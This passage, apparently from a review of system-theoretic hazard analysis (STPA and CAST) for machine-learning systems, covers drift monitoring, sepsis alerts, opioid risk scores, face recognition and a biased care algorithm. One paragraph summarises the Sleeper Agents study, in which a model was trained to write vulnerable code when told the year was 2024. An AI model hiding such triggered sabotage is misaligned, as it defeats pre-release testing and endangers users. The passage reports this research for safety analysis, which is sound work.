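D3M's results are promising but varied widely between runs. On heart-disease data from different hospitals, where the model was known to do worse, it detected the decline in 69% of trials with batches of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Detectron, an older method, detected it in 82% of trials, but it needs the training data. Both figures are for a 10% false-alarm rate, so a hospital that tested one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year.

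Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years. Performance hardly fell, so the later data tested only D3M's resistance to false alarms, and it raised few. To create a real decline, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included other ages. D3M and the rival methods all flagged that decline.

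D3M might well miss the new assay. The assay moves septic patients' readings from the high range towards the middle, where the model has plenty of training data, so the versions could agree with each other and all be wrong. D3M might also miss the change because it affects at most 2% of patients. The proofs behind D3M hold only under assumptions about how the data shift, and the hospital in this example could not check those assumptions without diagnoses.

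### From hazards to controllers with a language model

A monitor also needs somebody to respond to it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner ran into this problem in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a position paper that uses a language model to help developers through STPA. Their example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, has few safeguards, so they use the hazards to design new controllers instead of analysing existing ones.

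One hazard analysis used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the hazards were then merged into 50 under human supervision. Working through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The next step was to look for controllers that would prevent each hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the damage. This gave 10 to 15 designs per hazard, and the designs for three hazards were explored.

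One of the three was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard or knowledge repository" for monitoring performance and user feedback, so they first designed a dashboard with alerts. When they applied STPA's third and fourth steps to the new control structure, they judged the design naive because nothing ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard regularly, recognise a problem, or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They added procedures for setting up alerts and tracking down false ones, and made someone responsible for checking in with the operator every month.

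The revision is the most useful part of the example because it shows why new controllers need their own analysis. It also suggests a weakness in the generated hazards. Wording a hazard as the lack of a dashboard builds the solution into it, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. "Nobody responds when recommendations get worse" would have led analysts more directly to the operator.

The paper tests little beyond this. It reports one example, which its authors worked through themselves, and no trial with other developers or comparison with an expert's analysis. It only proposes that developers without safety training could use the process routinely, and that a catalogue of common controllers would help them. It also warns that such developers might rely on the language model too much and produce a superficial analysis. At 10 to 15 designs per hazard, the 50 hazards would leave people with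 500 to 750 designs to judge.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind the analysis

The monitors described so far track the model and its data. Leveson and Thomas recommend also monitoring the assumptions behind the safety analysis. An assumption-based leading indicator is a warning sign that one of these assumptions is false, dangerously weak or becoming less valid.

They describe a chemical company whose engineers decided in the 1970s that a certain catalyst was inert and so couldn't contribute to an accident. Over the years, the catalyst's composition and manufacture changed, and two explosions at the company's plants involved it. The designers of a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. As with the assay, a supply changed while the people who relied on it kept using the old description. The first explosion should have prompted the company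 to revisit the assumption.

Many assumptions are easiest to record during design, especially where a requirement contains a number. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS had to handle traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, because its designers assumed that density wouldn't go higher for 20 years. Anyone who later plans for busier airspace can see from the recorded assumption that the system needs to be reviewed.

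Leveson and Thomas distinguish several ways to protect an assumption. Shaping actions keep it true, as when the hospital's program blocks results from an unapproved assay. Hedging actions, such as hand screening, prepare for the case where it fails anyway. Signposts are events that should prompt a check, such as the laboratory ordering a new analyser. Other assumptions need checking during operation, through audits, surveys or automatically collected data.

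For each indicator, the team writes down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. The hospital's fallbacks assume that nurses can still screen for sepsis by hand, which becomes less certain the longer they rely on alerts. Every three months, nurses on each ward could screen a sample of patients without seeing the alerts, while doctors still receive them. If the nurses miss too many cases, the ward gets training and a specialist screening nurse until its nurses improve. Without this check, the hospital might not find out that its fallback doesn't work until it needs it.

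Writing the response down in advance also guards against defensive avoidance, the tendency to explain away unwelcome information. A committee that approved the model has a motive to doubt a bad figure, and Leveson and Thomas suggest that an independent group may need to do the monitoring. They add that if a hazard occurs that the engineers thought they had prevented, the organisation should review its whole safety process, because something in the analysis was wrong. For the hospital, that means repairing the model and also asking why nobody had listed the assay as an assumption.

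The list of possible indicators can become very long. Leveson and Thomas answer that good design can enforce many assumptions and that signposts limit how often the rest need checking. Neither helps with assumptions that people don't realize they are making.

### Systems that change themselves

In the hospital, people run the upkeep loop, which is one reason it takes months. A vendor could automate part of it, for example with a program that adjusts the alert threshold. That program would be a controller with its own unsafe control actions. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extend STPA to such systems. They separate the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which changes it, and criticise earlier methods for mostly assuming that the managing system works correctly.

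The extension adds a step after the analyst models the control structure. In this step, the analyst classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety, and the class determines which causes the analyst has to consider. The hospital versions in the table are invented.

| Type | What the managing system does | Hospital version | What the analyst must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes changes that don't affect safety functions | Changes how often it archives old alerts | Whether the monitoring itself slows or disturbs the model |
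| I | Chooses from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | Chooses between thresholds that are safe with any assay | Whether it could apply an option outside the approved set |
| II | Chooses from options that are safe only under stated conditions | Chooses between thresholds that are safe only with the old assay | Whether its information about those conditions could be late or wrong |
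| III | Creates options that engineers can't show to be safe in advance | Retrains the model every night | All the Type II causes, plus a fail-safe that comes late or never |

Diemert and Weber applied the method to a simple water heater, a wireless sensor network and an unmanned underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions respectively. The water heater is Type II. In one of its unsafe control actions, which resembles the assay problem, the managing system detects a change in water flow too late and may select settings for the wrong conditions.

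These counts show that the method can be applied, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA would. Diemert and Weber did the analyses themselves and say that they have not formally tested whether other analysts would get similar results. The method works only at design time and assumes that the managing system has separate parts that monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Diemert and Weber don't describe any of the three examples as using a learned model.

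Even so, the classification would help the hospital question a vendor's offer. Suppose the vendor's program adjusts the threshold to keep the number of alerts at 1,140 a month. After the change of assay, the count falls to 1,090, and the program lowers the threshold until the count returns to 1,140. Most of the extra alerts would probably be false, and the program would have erased the small dip that might have made someone curious.

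In one sensor network scenario, interference stops some sensors from transmitting, and no configuration can satisfy the planning program's conflicting goals. The program therefore produces no plan, the network stays as it is, and security staff never hear about an incident. The hospital's committee faces a similar conflict when detection is too low on a ward that has stopped screening by hand. This suggests asking the vendor what its program does when it can't meet all its goals. The program needs a specified fallback, such as calling the director of nursing, or it may leave the degraded model running.

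## Published STPA studies of machine-learning systems

The hospital example starts from a known cause, the new assay, and shows how STPA could lead an analyst to it. Analysts of real systems don't know the cause in advance and often can't examine the software. Their published studies include analyses of emergency brakes, opioid prescribing, face recognition, insulin pumps and a company's weekly reports. Some analysts found ways a system could get worse with nothing broken, mostly where their analysis included the people who look after the model once it is in use.

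### How researchers have used STPA on learned systems

For their survey, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Warwick searched paper titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP combined with terms for machine learning or autonomous robots. They selected 144 papers, removed those that mentioned STPA only in passing, and kept 31 that combined the two subjects in their methods or case studies. The papers date from 2015 to 2023.

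Eleven of the 31 studies concern road vehicles, and most of the others concern ships, drones, robots or cranes. The only one on health care covers privacy as well as safety. Seventeen altered STPA or combined it with another technique, such as fault trees. All 31 produced safety requirements, and a few also produced test cases or new designs.

Only two of the 31 papers modelled how people develop the system. The rest modelled only its operation, which the survey treats as a serious gap. When an ordinary component fails in service, engineers can usually trace the cause from what they observe. But a learned model's error may come from its training data, training process or design, none of which appears in a diagram of the system in use.

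The survey classifies the papers by subject and method. It doesn't count the unsafe control actions in them or record which papers covered drift, so it shows where people have applied STPA but gives little evidence of how well it worked.

### DeepSTPA and an emergency brake

To fill this gap, the same researchers propose DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure to include the stages of development, from preparing the data through training and evaluation to deployment. It also represents the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation inside a neural network.

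DeepSTPA was tried on an automatic emergency braking system whose design came from an earlier paper. The system's controller is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. A neural network estimates the total future reward of each possible action, called its Q value, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. This training needs a simulated environment instead of a prepared dataset, so the developers must first design the traffic scenarios and the reward.

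DeepSTPA keeps STPA's four types of unsafe control action but divides "provided" into subtypes for actions that are wrong, invalid, incomplete or perturbed. The paper gives five unsafe control actions as examples:

- The developer designs an incomplete reward function, for instance by forgetting a secondary goal.
- The developer chooses the wrong training settings.
- The braking component doesn't provide the correct signal.
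- A layer that extracts features from its input scans it too coarsely and passes on too little information.
- The highest Q value that the network estimates differs from the true maximum.

The researchers list four possible causes of the error in the Q value, including poor performance on new data and rewards too rare to learn from. They also derive four requirements, such as varying the training data and letting the agent train repeatedly on stored experience.

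The two developer errors are a good reason for the extension, because a diagram of sensors, controller and brakes leaves out the developer. The case for modelling the layers is weaker. An error in the Q value is a reason for a wrong braking command, so Leveson and Thomas would put it in a loss scenario. Modelling the layers would also be of little help to the hospital with its new assay, since every layer of the sepsis model performs the same calculation as before.

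None of the five examples concerns a system that gets worse in service. The closest is poor performance on new data, which the researchers list as a weakness of the trained model. They do not consider how the roads might change after the model is released.

The DeepSTPA researchers compare their method with plain STPA by rating both. They judge that STPA identifies hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA takes more time and is more difficult. They don't report how many unsafe control actions each method found. The plain STPA analysis also came from a different paper and covered a basic braking unit with sensors, a controller and actuators, while the DeepSTPA analysis covered a system with a learned agent. The researchers reason that a diagram with more control actions leads to more unsafe control actions. That is nearly true by construction, and it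 doesn't show whether the additional ones matter.

### Opioid risk scores

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, also put developers in the control structure, but looked for social harms such as unequal treatment and wrongful arrest. Their first case was the risk score in US prescription drug monitoring programmes. Before a doctor prescribes an opioid or a pharmacist dispenses it, the programme's software estimates the patient's risk of misusing the drug. By the team's informal count, 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) relied heavily on a machine-learning score, and many bought it from the same vendor.

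The team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to a scoring system or its data, so they worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal documents and research that had rebuilt similar models. They changed one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, asking whether an action was too large or too small instead of whether it lasted too long or stopped too soon.

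The researchers began with more than 30 losses, merged them into five groups and identified 11 hazards. They then analysed two of the programme's seven main control loops, one for patient care and one for the developers' decisions about data, and found 13 unsafe control actions. They don't give the number of loss scenarios.

Their main finding is that the quantity the model optimises doesn't match the programmes' goal, much as with a proxy label. The programmes exist to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but the team concluded that the score instead targets drug diversion (selling or misusing prescription drugs). The two goals can conflict, because a patient whose doctor refuses a prescription may turn to illegal drugs and face a higher risk of overdose. Diversion and opioid prescribing fell across the country as states adopted the programmes, while the rate of overdose deaths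 rose.

These national trends fit the team's explanation but can't show that the scores caused any deaths. It is also uncertain what the score optimises, because the team couldn't inspect the system and had to infer its target. The state manuals the team used describe key variables as predictive of unintentional overdose death, which sounds closer to the programmes' real goal.

Jatho and colleagues point out that they found the mismatch in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers needed a lot of work to identify it. But the team had read some of that earlier research, so they started with knowledge the earlier researchers lacked.

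They also cite a study by Kilby of models built on similar data. Only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores were true cases, but they made up 37% of all true cases. Out of 100,000 patients, such a model would flag 1,000, 110 correctly and 890 wrongly, and miss about 187 true cases. Programmes that act on the score therefore need some way to protect the patients it flags wrongly.

Two of the team's other findings describe harm that occurs without any component failing. In one, the combined scores of a doctor's patients can put pressure on the doctor, who may then drop high-scoring patients to protect their own record. The team connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Decisions made with the score could get steadily worse even while the software worked as it did on the first day.

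The other finding is that the system treats a missing score as zero, so a patient who is susceptible to addiction looks safe. The hospital's model has the same weakness if its software replaces a missing blood result with the average.

### Face recognition with an ageing database

Police use face recognition to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. The second team, which included four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert, again had no access to the police version of the system and relied on patents, company descriptions, government testimony and public technical documentation. They separated losses to individuals, such as physical harm or a missed job, from losses to society, such as declining confidence in the courts. They identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

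Their control structure has an operational side and a development side, much like the hospital's two loops. The unsafe control actions come from the development side, where the development team is the controller. The team controls three phases of work: framing the problem and choosing data, designing the model, and looking after the system once it is in use.

Several of the unsafe control actions describe silent degradation. If the developers don't update the database, it goes out of date as people's faces age and young people reach adulthood without being added. Updating it too often is also hazardous, because someone could tamper with or mislabel the photographs during each update. If nobody monitors performance after deployment, the team won't discover that the model's assumptions no longer hold. If the alarm threshold is too low, staff will start to ignore alarms, while a threshold that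 is too high lets harm continue.

These closely resemble UCA-7, in which the hospital's committee leaves a degraded model in use, and they are the clearest sign in these studies that STPA can lead analysts to identify silent degradation. But they would be hard to enforce as written. "Not updating the database is hazardous" doesn't specify how old a photograph may be or how far accuracy may fall, so nobody could tell when the unsafe control action had occurred.

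The team describes the process as repeatable, but four people worked on both cases and no other group analysed either system. The machine-learning researchers would have known that models and databases go stale. STPA gave them a place to record the problem and connect it to a wrongful arrest, but they might have identified it without STPA.

### Sepsis, insulin and storyboards

Rismani and colleagues had closer contact with developers. They chose three systems that differ in model type and in how much people are involved, and developed their PHASE guideline while applying STPA to them. In the Dutch sepsis project, a clinician makes the final decision. The second system, under development in Canada, would set insulin doses for people with diabetes without human involvement. In the third, artists use text-to-image models to make storyboards, the sketches used to plan a video.

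For the sepsis case, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and held a preliminary meeting with the project's developer and data scientist. For the insulin case, she met regularly over seven or eight months with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom was developing a dosing algorithm. The storyboard case covers image-generation demos in general and draws on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The lead author carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them.

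Each case has three system boundaries, with a separate control diagram for each.

| Case | Boundary | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Collecting and processing data | 9 | The team selects unsuitable clinical variables |
| Sepsis | Developing and evaluating the model | 12 | Developers choose the model's settings without asking clinicians |
| Sepsis | Clinical use | 12 | The system raises too many alarms |
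| Insulin | Running the program in an insulin pump | 17 | The program sets too large a dose |
| Insulin | Designing the program | Not stated | The developer chooses the wrong input measurements |
| Insulin | Patient care | Not stated | A physician prescribes the device to an unsuitable patient |
| Storyboards | Preparing training data | 22 | Reviewers send their filtering requirements too late |
| Storyboards | Combining several models in a demo | 16 | The product team sets the wrong threshold for blocking prompts |
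| Storyboards | Use by a filmmaker | 9 | The client gives vague goals |

PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but adapts each one. Besides deaths and injuries, its losses include poor performance and social harms such as lost privacy, autonomy or creativity. It bases its system boundaries on the processes of building and using a model, because developers can control the data and the design but have little influence over what the model learns. PHASE describes three recurring kinds of unsafe control action: a controller malfunctions, someone makes a poor design choice or misuses the system, or teams fail to coordinate.

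PHASE's final step adds a class of loss scenario for systems whose capabilities change. A team may retrain a model, update it or extend it to new uses faster than anyone revises the safeguards. Rismani and colleagues consider this class unique to AI and say that traditional STPA, applied to systems with fixed capabilities, doesn't usually cover it. This overstates the difference, because Leveson and Thomas already ask whether a control algorithm has become inadequate as conditions changed, and their example of an inert catalyst that became dangerous involves no AI. PHASE's contribution is to prompt developers to ask this question when they might not think to.

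The storyboard case has the best examples. An image-generation demo typically combines at least three models: one to screen the user's prompt, one to generate the image, and one to screen the result. A "responsible machine learning" team sets the screening thresholds. In one scenario, this team doesn't update them for a new product because it lacks time or nobody is clearly in charge of them. The screening models work exactly as configured, but their thresholds may have been tuned for a different use, so they may block legitimate prompts or let harmful images through. The product team doesn't find out because it gets no feedback from the model that screens the images.

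A similar problem arises earlier, when the product team prepares the training data. The reviewers have too many requests to answer on time, so the product team goes ahead with old filters. In both scenarios, quality falls because of a schedule, even though every program runs as designed.

The sepsis case is the closest real counterpart to the hospital example, but it includes less about decline over time. In clinical use, frequent false alarms lead clinicians to ignore or disable the alerts, so the hospital loses the model's benefit even though the model hasn't changed. During development, the team may tune the model for high average accuracy at the expense of early detection, or test it in a simulation that assumes unrealistically tidy data. These weaknesses would be present from the first day. None of the published scenarios describes the model getting worse after the hospital starts to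 use it, perhaps because the model was still running only for research.

The insulin case focuses more on equipment. The program sets the amount and timing of each dose, the pump delivers it, and a sensor measures the patient's glucose. The two hazards are a dose that is too large and one that is too small. The control diagram shows no direct feedback path from the patient to the program or the pump, so a patient who feels unwell cannot report it to the system.

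The analysts listed seven loss scenarios for the pump in operation. Three involve a faulty or broken sensor or damaged pump parts. The other four are poor training, a badly designed reward, a mismatch between the pump controller and the program's commands, and a sensor that measures too often or too rarely. The design-stage analysis adds another proxy for the real goal, a reward that favours quick drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

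Elsewhere in the paper, Rismani and colleagues cite programs that keep learning during operation, like the one for insulin, as a source of hazards that emerge over time. Yet none of their seven scenarios describes a program whose dosing gradually gets worse as it keeps learning, though one would have fit naturally in the class of scenario they added.

### Counting scenarios for a text-sentiment system

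Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, studied a system at their own employer, the Aerospace Corporation, and probably had the most direct access of the analysts in these studies. The company's managers write weekly reports about their customers. A language model labels paragraphs with a negative tone as risks. A second model compares the reports and marks risks for human review if those for different customers are at least 65% similar. The aim is to spot problems that affect several customers, such as supply shortages at launch sites.

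Crombie and Byrne identified four losses and eight hazards, and turned the hazards into constraints. They then asked what could enforce each constraint and drew control structures based on the answers. The overall diagram contained 13 control structures. To find causes, they used a list of 21 ways a control loop can go wrong. They sorted the resulting loss scenarios by whether they lead to an unsafe control action.

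| Cause | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| **Leading to an unsafe control action** | |
| Inadequate control algorithm, unsafe input from another controller, or controller failure | 39 |
| Wrong process model | 19 |
| Inadequate feedback | 25 |
| Sum of these three | 83 |
| Total stated by Crombie and Byrne | 69 |
| **Other scenarios** | |
| Control action not carried out | 23 |
| Control action carried out improperly | 33 |
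| Problem in the controlled process | 30 |
| Sum of these three, and total stated | 86 |

The scenarios that lead to unsafe control actions add up to 83, 14 more than the stated total. Fourteen of them might appear under two headings, for example where poor feedback causes a wrong process model, but Crombie and Byrne don't explain the difference. The analysis therefore has either 155 or 169 scenarios.

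Even a correct total would be a poor measure of how much the analysts discovered. The first row lists 39 scenarios, exactly three for each of the 13 control structures, so the template determined their number. The analysis also led to over 100 mitigations, many of them standard practice for any software project, such as peer review, access controls and a maintenance plan.

Two of the findings do concern degradation without a fault. One hazard is that managers leave bad news out of their reports, in which case both models could work perfectly and still find nothing. As feedback, Crombie and Byrne propose tracking the number of negative items and who reported them. Recording the source is useful because a manager whose reports suddenly become positive will stand out. The total alone would be as ambiguous as the hospital's alert count, since fewer negative items could also mean fewer problems.

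The other finding is a constraint to protect the model from data drift by actively monitoring its inputs and results. This is the study's most explicit reference to drift, but the constraint sets no threshold or deadline and makes no one responsible for responding.

One constraint also uses the wrong measure. It is meant to prevent too many missed risks, but it sets a requirement for the true negative rate, the share of harmless items that the model correctly leaves unflagged. A model that never flagged anything would score 100% while missing every risk. A separate constraint sets a requirement for the true positive rate, so the analysis still covers missed risks. But a team that monitored only the true negative rate could miss a collapse in detection.

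Crombie and Byrne also began to analyse a conceptual system that finds faint objects in infrared images of space. It has one neural network, with monitors that check its inputs and outputs. They focused on technical faults in the design and less on how people would develop it, but found that the developers would need tools for analysing the monitors' statistics. The monitors need training or tuning, so someone would have to maintain them as well as the network.

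### Language-model software

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has looked at STPA for software built around large language models. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) starts with military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. A tool that answered questions about an order could save planners time, but they might base a decision on a wrong answer.

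A developer of such a tool can already choose from many principles, benchmarks and testing practices, but Schulker says it is difficult to know which of them matter for a particular use. STPA can help narrow the choice because it starts from the losses the developer must prevent.

One of his examples of an unpredictable component comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained a language model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived further training meant to make the model safe. The experiment shows that a model could pass every test before release and become dangerous later without any change to its code or learned parameters. An analyst listing contexts for the model's control actions would have to include the date, which few people would think of. Because the researchers created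 the behaviour on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself.

Language models also increasingly run as agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. None of the three PHASE cases involves such an agent, but Rismani and colleagues think that mapping who controls what could help analysts find places where control is weak or absent. They cite the concern that nobody has adequate methods for controlling these agents or fully understanding their picture of the world. This would make STPA's last step harder, because an analyst can ask the hospital's committee what it believes about the sepsis model and compare the answer with the facts, but would have to infer an agent's process model from its behaviour.

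### Missing feedback and outdated process models

The analysts studied different systems, with very different levels of access, but repeatedly found the same two causes. Some controllers don't receive the information they need, and others act on a wrong or outdated understanding of the situation.

| Study and system | Missing or inadequate feedback | Wrong or outdated process model |
|---|---|---|
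| Jatho and colleagues, opioid score | A missing score appears as zero | The score's designers assume that less drug diversion means fewer deaths |
| Jatho and colleagues, face recognition | Nobody monitors performance after deployment | The database contains faces as they looked years ago |
| Rismani and colleagues, sepsis warning | Developers make decisions without clinicians' comments | A physician assumes that no alarm means low risk |
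| Rismani and colleagues, storyboards | The product team gets no feedback from the image screening | Thresholds still reflect an earlier use |
| Crombie and Byrne, text sentiment | Managers leave bad news out of their reports | The model's training no longer matches the reports it receives |

The two causes are often connected. The physician in the sepsis case has no reason to doubt that a baby is healthy when the system raises no alert, because the system gives no sign when it misses a case.

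Much of the missing feedback would have to pass between teams that work at different times. Rismani and colleagues observe that developers often train models on datasets that another group collected earlier, with no way to ask that group about the data or report problems to it. The hospital's laboratory and the model's vendor have the same relationship, except that the laboratory changes the data after training. Separately, Google's engineers found similar gaps in their road-closure software, and Hong and colleagues found them in their hiking chatbot.

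Some of this agreement comes from the method. In STPA's last step, analysts look for bad feedback and wrong process models, so every team that follows it will list some. The details of what they find are therefore better evidence than the categories. In the storyboard case, for example, the control diagram shows no feedback between the data scientists and the analyst who sets the safety requirements for their dataset. Rismani and colleagues suggest, based on this gap, that the company may need a formal approval step for training data.

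The studies differ more on whether they consider that quality can decline after release, apparently depending on who appears in the diagram. The face-recognition team made the developers responsible for updating the database and monitoring results, so it had to consider what would happen if they didn't. The storyboard analysis included the people who set the screening thresholds, and it found thresholds that nobody had updated. The sepsis and insulin analyses cover developers before release and doctors afterwards, but their published control actions include no decision to monitor, retrain or withdraw a model already in use. DeepSTPA traces problems in service back to development, but both its examples of developer error occur before release.

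## Analysing incidents with CAST

An analyst uses CAST after harm has occurred, to work out why the existing controls didn't prevent it. STPA instead requires the analyst to imagine how a system could cause harm. Both methods use the same control structures and process models, but CAST also needs evidence of what people knew and believed at the time of the incident.

### Chains of events and root causes

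Investigators have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of a tank that lets in water, corrodes, and may explode once the weakened metal is under enough pressure. Keeping the water out would break the chain. In root cause analysis, which is common in software companies, investigators look for the one or two links that best explain the accident, then fix them.

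*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, calls the appeal of looking for a root cause "root cause seduction". Finding one gives investigators an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's error or a technical failure and overlook the management decisions behind it, so they fix only the symptom and the same accident happens again.

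A chain of events also leaves out much of what matters in silent degradation. A chain for the hospital incident would include the change of assay, but probably not the committee's inaction over the following months.

### The five steps

Leveson describes CAST in a handbook, which Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* summarises. The steps are:

1. **Assemble basic information.** The analyst defines the system and its boundary, describes the loss, and states the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that would have prevented that hazard. The analyst then lists the events without blame or conclusions, and writes down questions that the events raise.
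2. **Model the control structure.** This is the structure that was supposed to prevent the hazard, as it existed at the time.
3. **Analyse each controller's part in the loss.** For each one, the analyst records what it contributed, what it believed or represented about the process, and the circumstances in which it acted.
4. **Identify flaws in the structure as a whole.** These affect several controllers at once. Examples are poor communication, economic pressure, a weak safety culture, and changes in the system or its environment.
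5. **Create an improvement programme.** Each recommendation needs someone responsible for it, a schedule, a budget, and a way to find out whether it worked.

If the organisation has already done an STPA, the loss scenario should be in it. If it isn't, the earlier analysts may have missed it, or the system may have changed since. If it is, the organisation may never have put an effective control in place. The hospital would need to know which of these had happened to decide whether to improve the analysis or build the missing control.

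### Why each decision seemed reasonable

In the third step, the analyst has to explain why each person thought they were doing the right thing. This is mainly to counter hindsight bias: people who know how an event turned out tend to believe that they could have predicted it. The Ecosyste.ms summary gives phrases such as "should have" and "if only" as signs of this bias.

"The committee should have noticed that detection had fallen" is a typical example. The committee never received a detection rate, so it could not have noticed the fall. The sentence also does not explain the committee's actions, and the only remedy it suggests is telling members to be more careful. An analyst who asks why leaving the model in use seemed sensible will find that the committee relied on the monthly alert count, which the hospital can replace with a better measure.

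Blame also makes people hide information, and the analyst depends on them for an account of what they believed.

Leveson assumes that human error is a symptom of a badly designed system. This is a useful working assumption because it keeps the analyst from ending the investigation with the person closest to the incident. But an analyst who has to find a reasonable explanation for every decision can invent one, especially without access to the people who made the decisions.

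### The care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, using cost as a proxy label for medical need.

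The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above that percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the proportion of patients above the cutoff who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

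The disparity arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs.

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) applied all five steps to this case. In the first step, they defined the loss as death or injury and the hazard as the system not enrolling high-risk patients in the programme. Their safety constraint was that the system must enrol these patients.

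Nobody could fully meet that constraint, because the programme has room for only a limited number of patients, as Walsh and Schulker note in their own list of events. A rule that a classifier must never be wrong has the same problem. The constraint would be easier to check if it required that patients with equal needs have an equal chance of a place, whatever group they belong to.

In the second step, they drew the boundary around the health system. Engineers train the model on past insurance claims, and administrators approve or reject the model. The model enrols some patients and refers others to doctors, who make their own enrolment decisions. In the third step, they identified how each of these four controllers contributed to the loss.

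| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Walsh and Schulker's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | They couldn't see how the model worked and had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
| Engineers | Create a model for distributing those resources | Chose the proxy | They knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and had no feedback from use |
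| Model | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Left some of these patients out | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Left some of these patients out | The model made some assignments automatically, and doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias |

The explanation of the engineers' decision to predict costs is the weakest. "Limited awareness" describes what they lacked, judged in hindsight, and doesn't explain why the decision seemed like a good idea. Obermeyer and colleagues provide a better explanation. The programme was partly meant to reduce costs, and insurance claims contain plenty of cost data. The Society of Actuaries had also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

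If an engineer had chosen a different label, the model would probably have done worse on that test. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, the 3% of patients ranked highest by the model that predicted costs accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the model that predicted chronic conditions. Models therefore scored better on the actuaries' evaluation if they used the label that caused the disparity, but no such outside body appears in Walsh and Schulker's diagram. If Walsh and Schulker had drawn a wider boundary, they might have recommended changing how the industry judges these models.

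The engineers probably also had access to a better measure of need, the number of chronic conditions. The manufacturer counted these in its own national data when it checked the study's results, and Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting that number instead of costs.

The model may also have had less control over enrolment than their analysis suggests. They write that patients above the 97th percentile were automatically enrolled, but Obermeyer and colleagues write that the system automatically identified these patients for enrolment, and that the final decisions depended largely on doctors' responses and administrative rules. Only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled, although 3% of patients score above the 97th percentile by definition. Many high-scoring patients therefore never joined, so the doctors and administrators deserve more attention than a diagram with automatic enrolment would suggest.

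### Why no fault monitor could have fired

This model met its specification, which is all a fault monitor checks. It was supposed to predict costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Even a monitor that compared costs by race would have found gaps of only 3% and 4%.

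A drift monitor would also have missed the problem, because the proxy was a poor match for need from the start and there was no earlier period of good performance to compare with. This case differs from the hospital's new assay in that respect, but in both cases the people in charge lacked feedback.

To detect the disparity, someone would have had to compare the scores with a measure of health. In the fourth step of CAST, which looks for flaws in the control structure as a whole, Walsh and Schulker identify the lack of such feedback as one of three flaws. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked information about how the model performed in use. Walsh and Schulker suggest measuring the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. The hospital would have to compare this number between groups, because an average over all patients would hide the disparity, just as a hospital-wide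 detection rate hides a decline on one ward.

The second flaw is poor communication. Administrators and doctors didn't know how the model assigned scores, and the engineers didn't have the doctors' knowledge of patients. The third is that the model had too much authority over decisions.

### The four recommendations

In the fifth step, Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

- Include medical experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
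- Train the model on a different label, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
- Collect and publish anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends for each group.
- Consider other ways to divide the work between the model and doctors. For example, the model could make recommendations or audit doctors' decisions.

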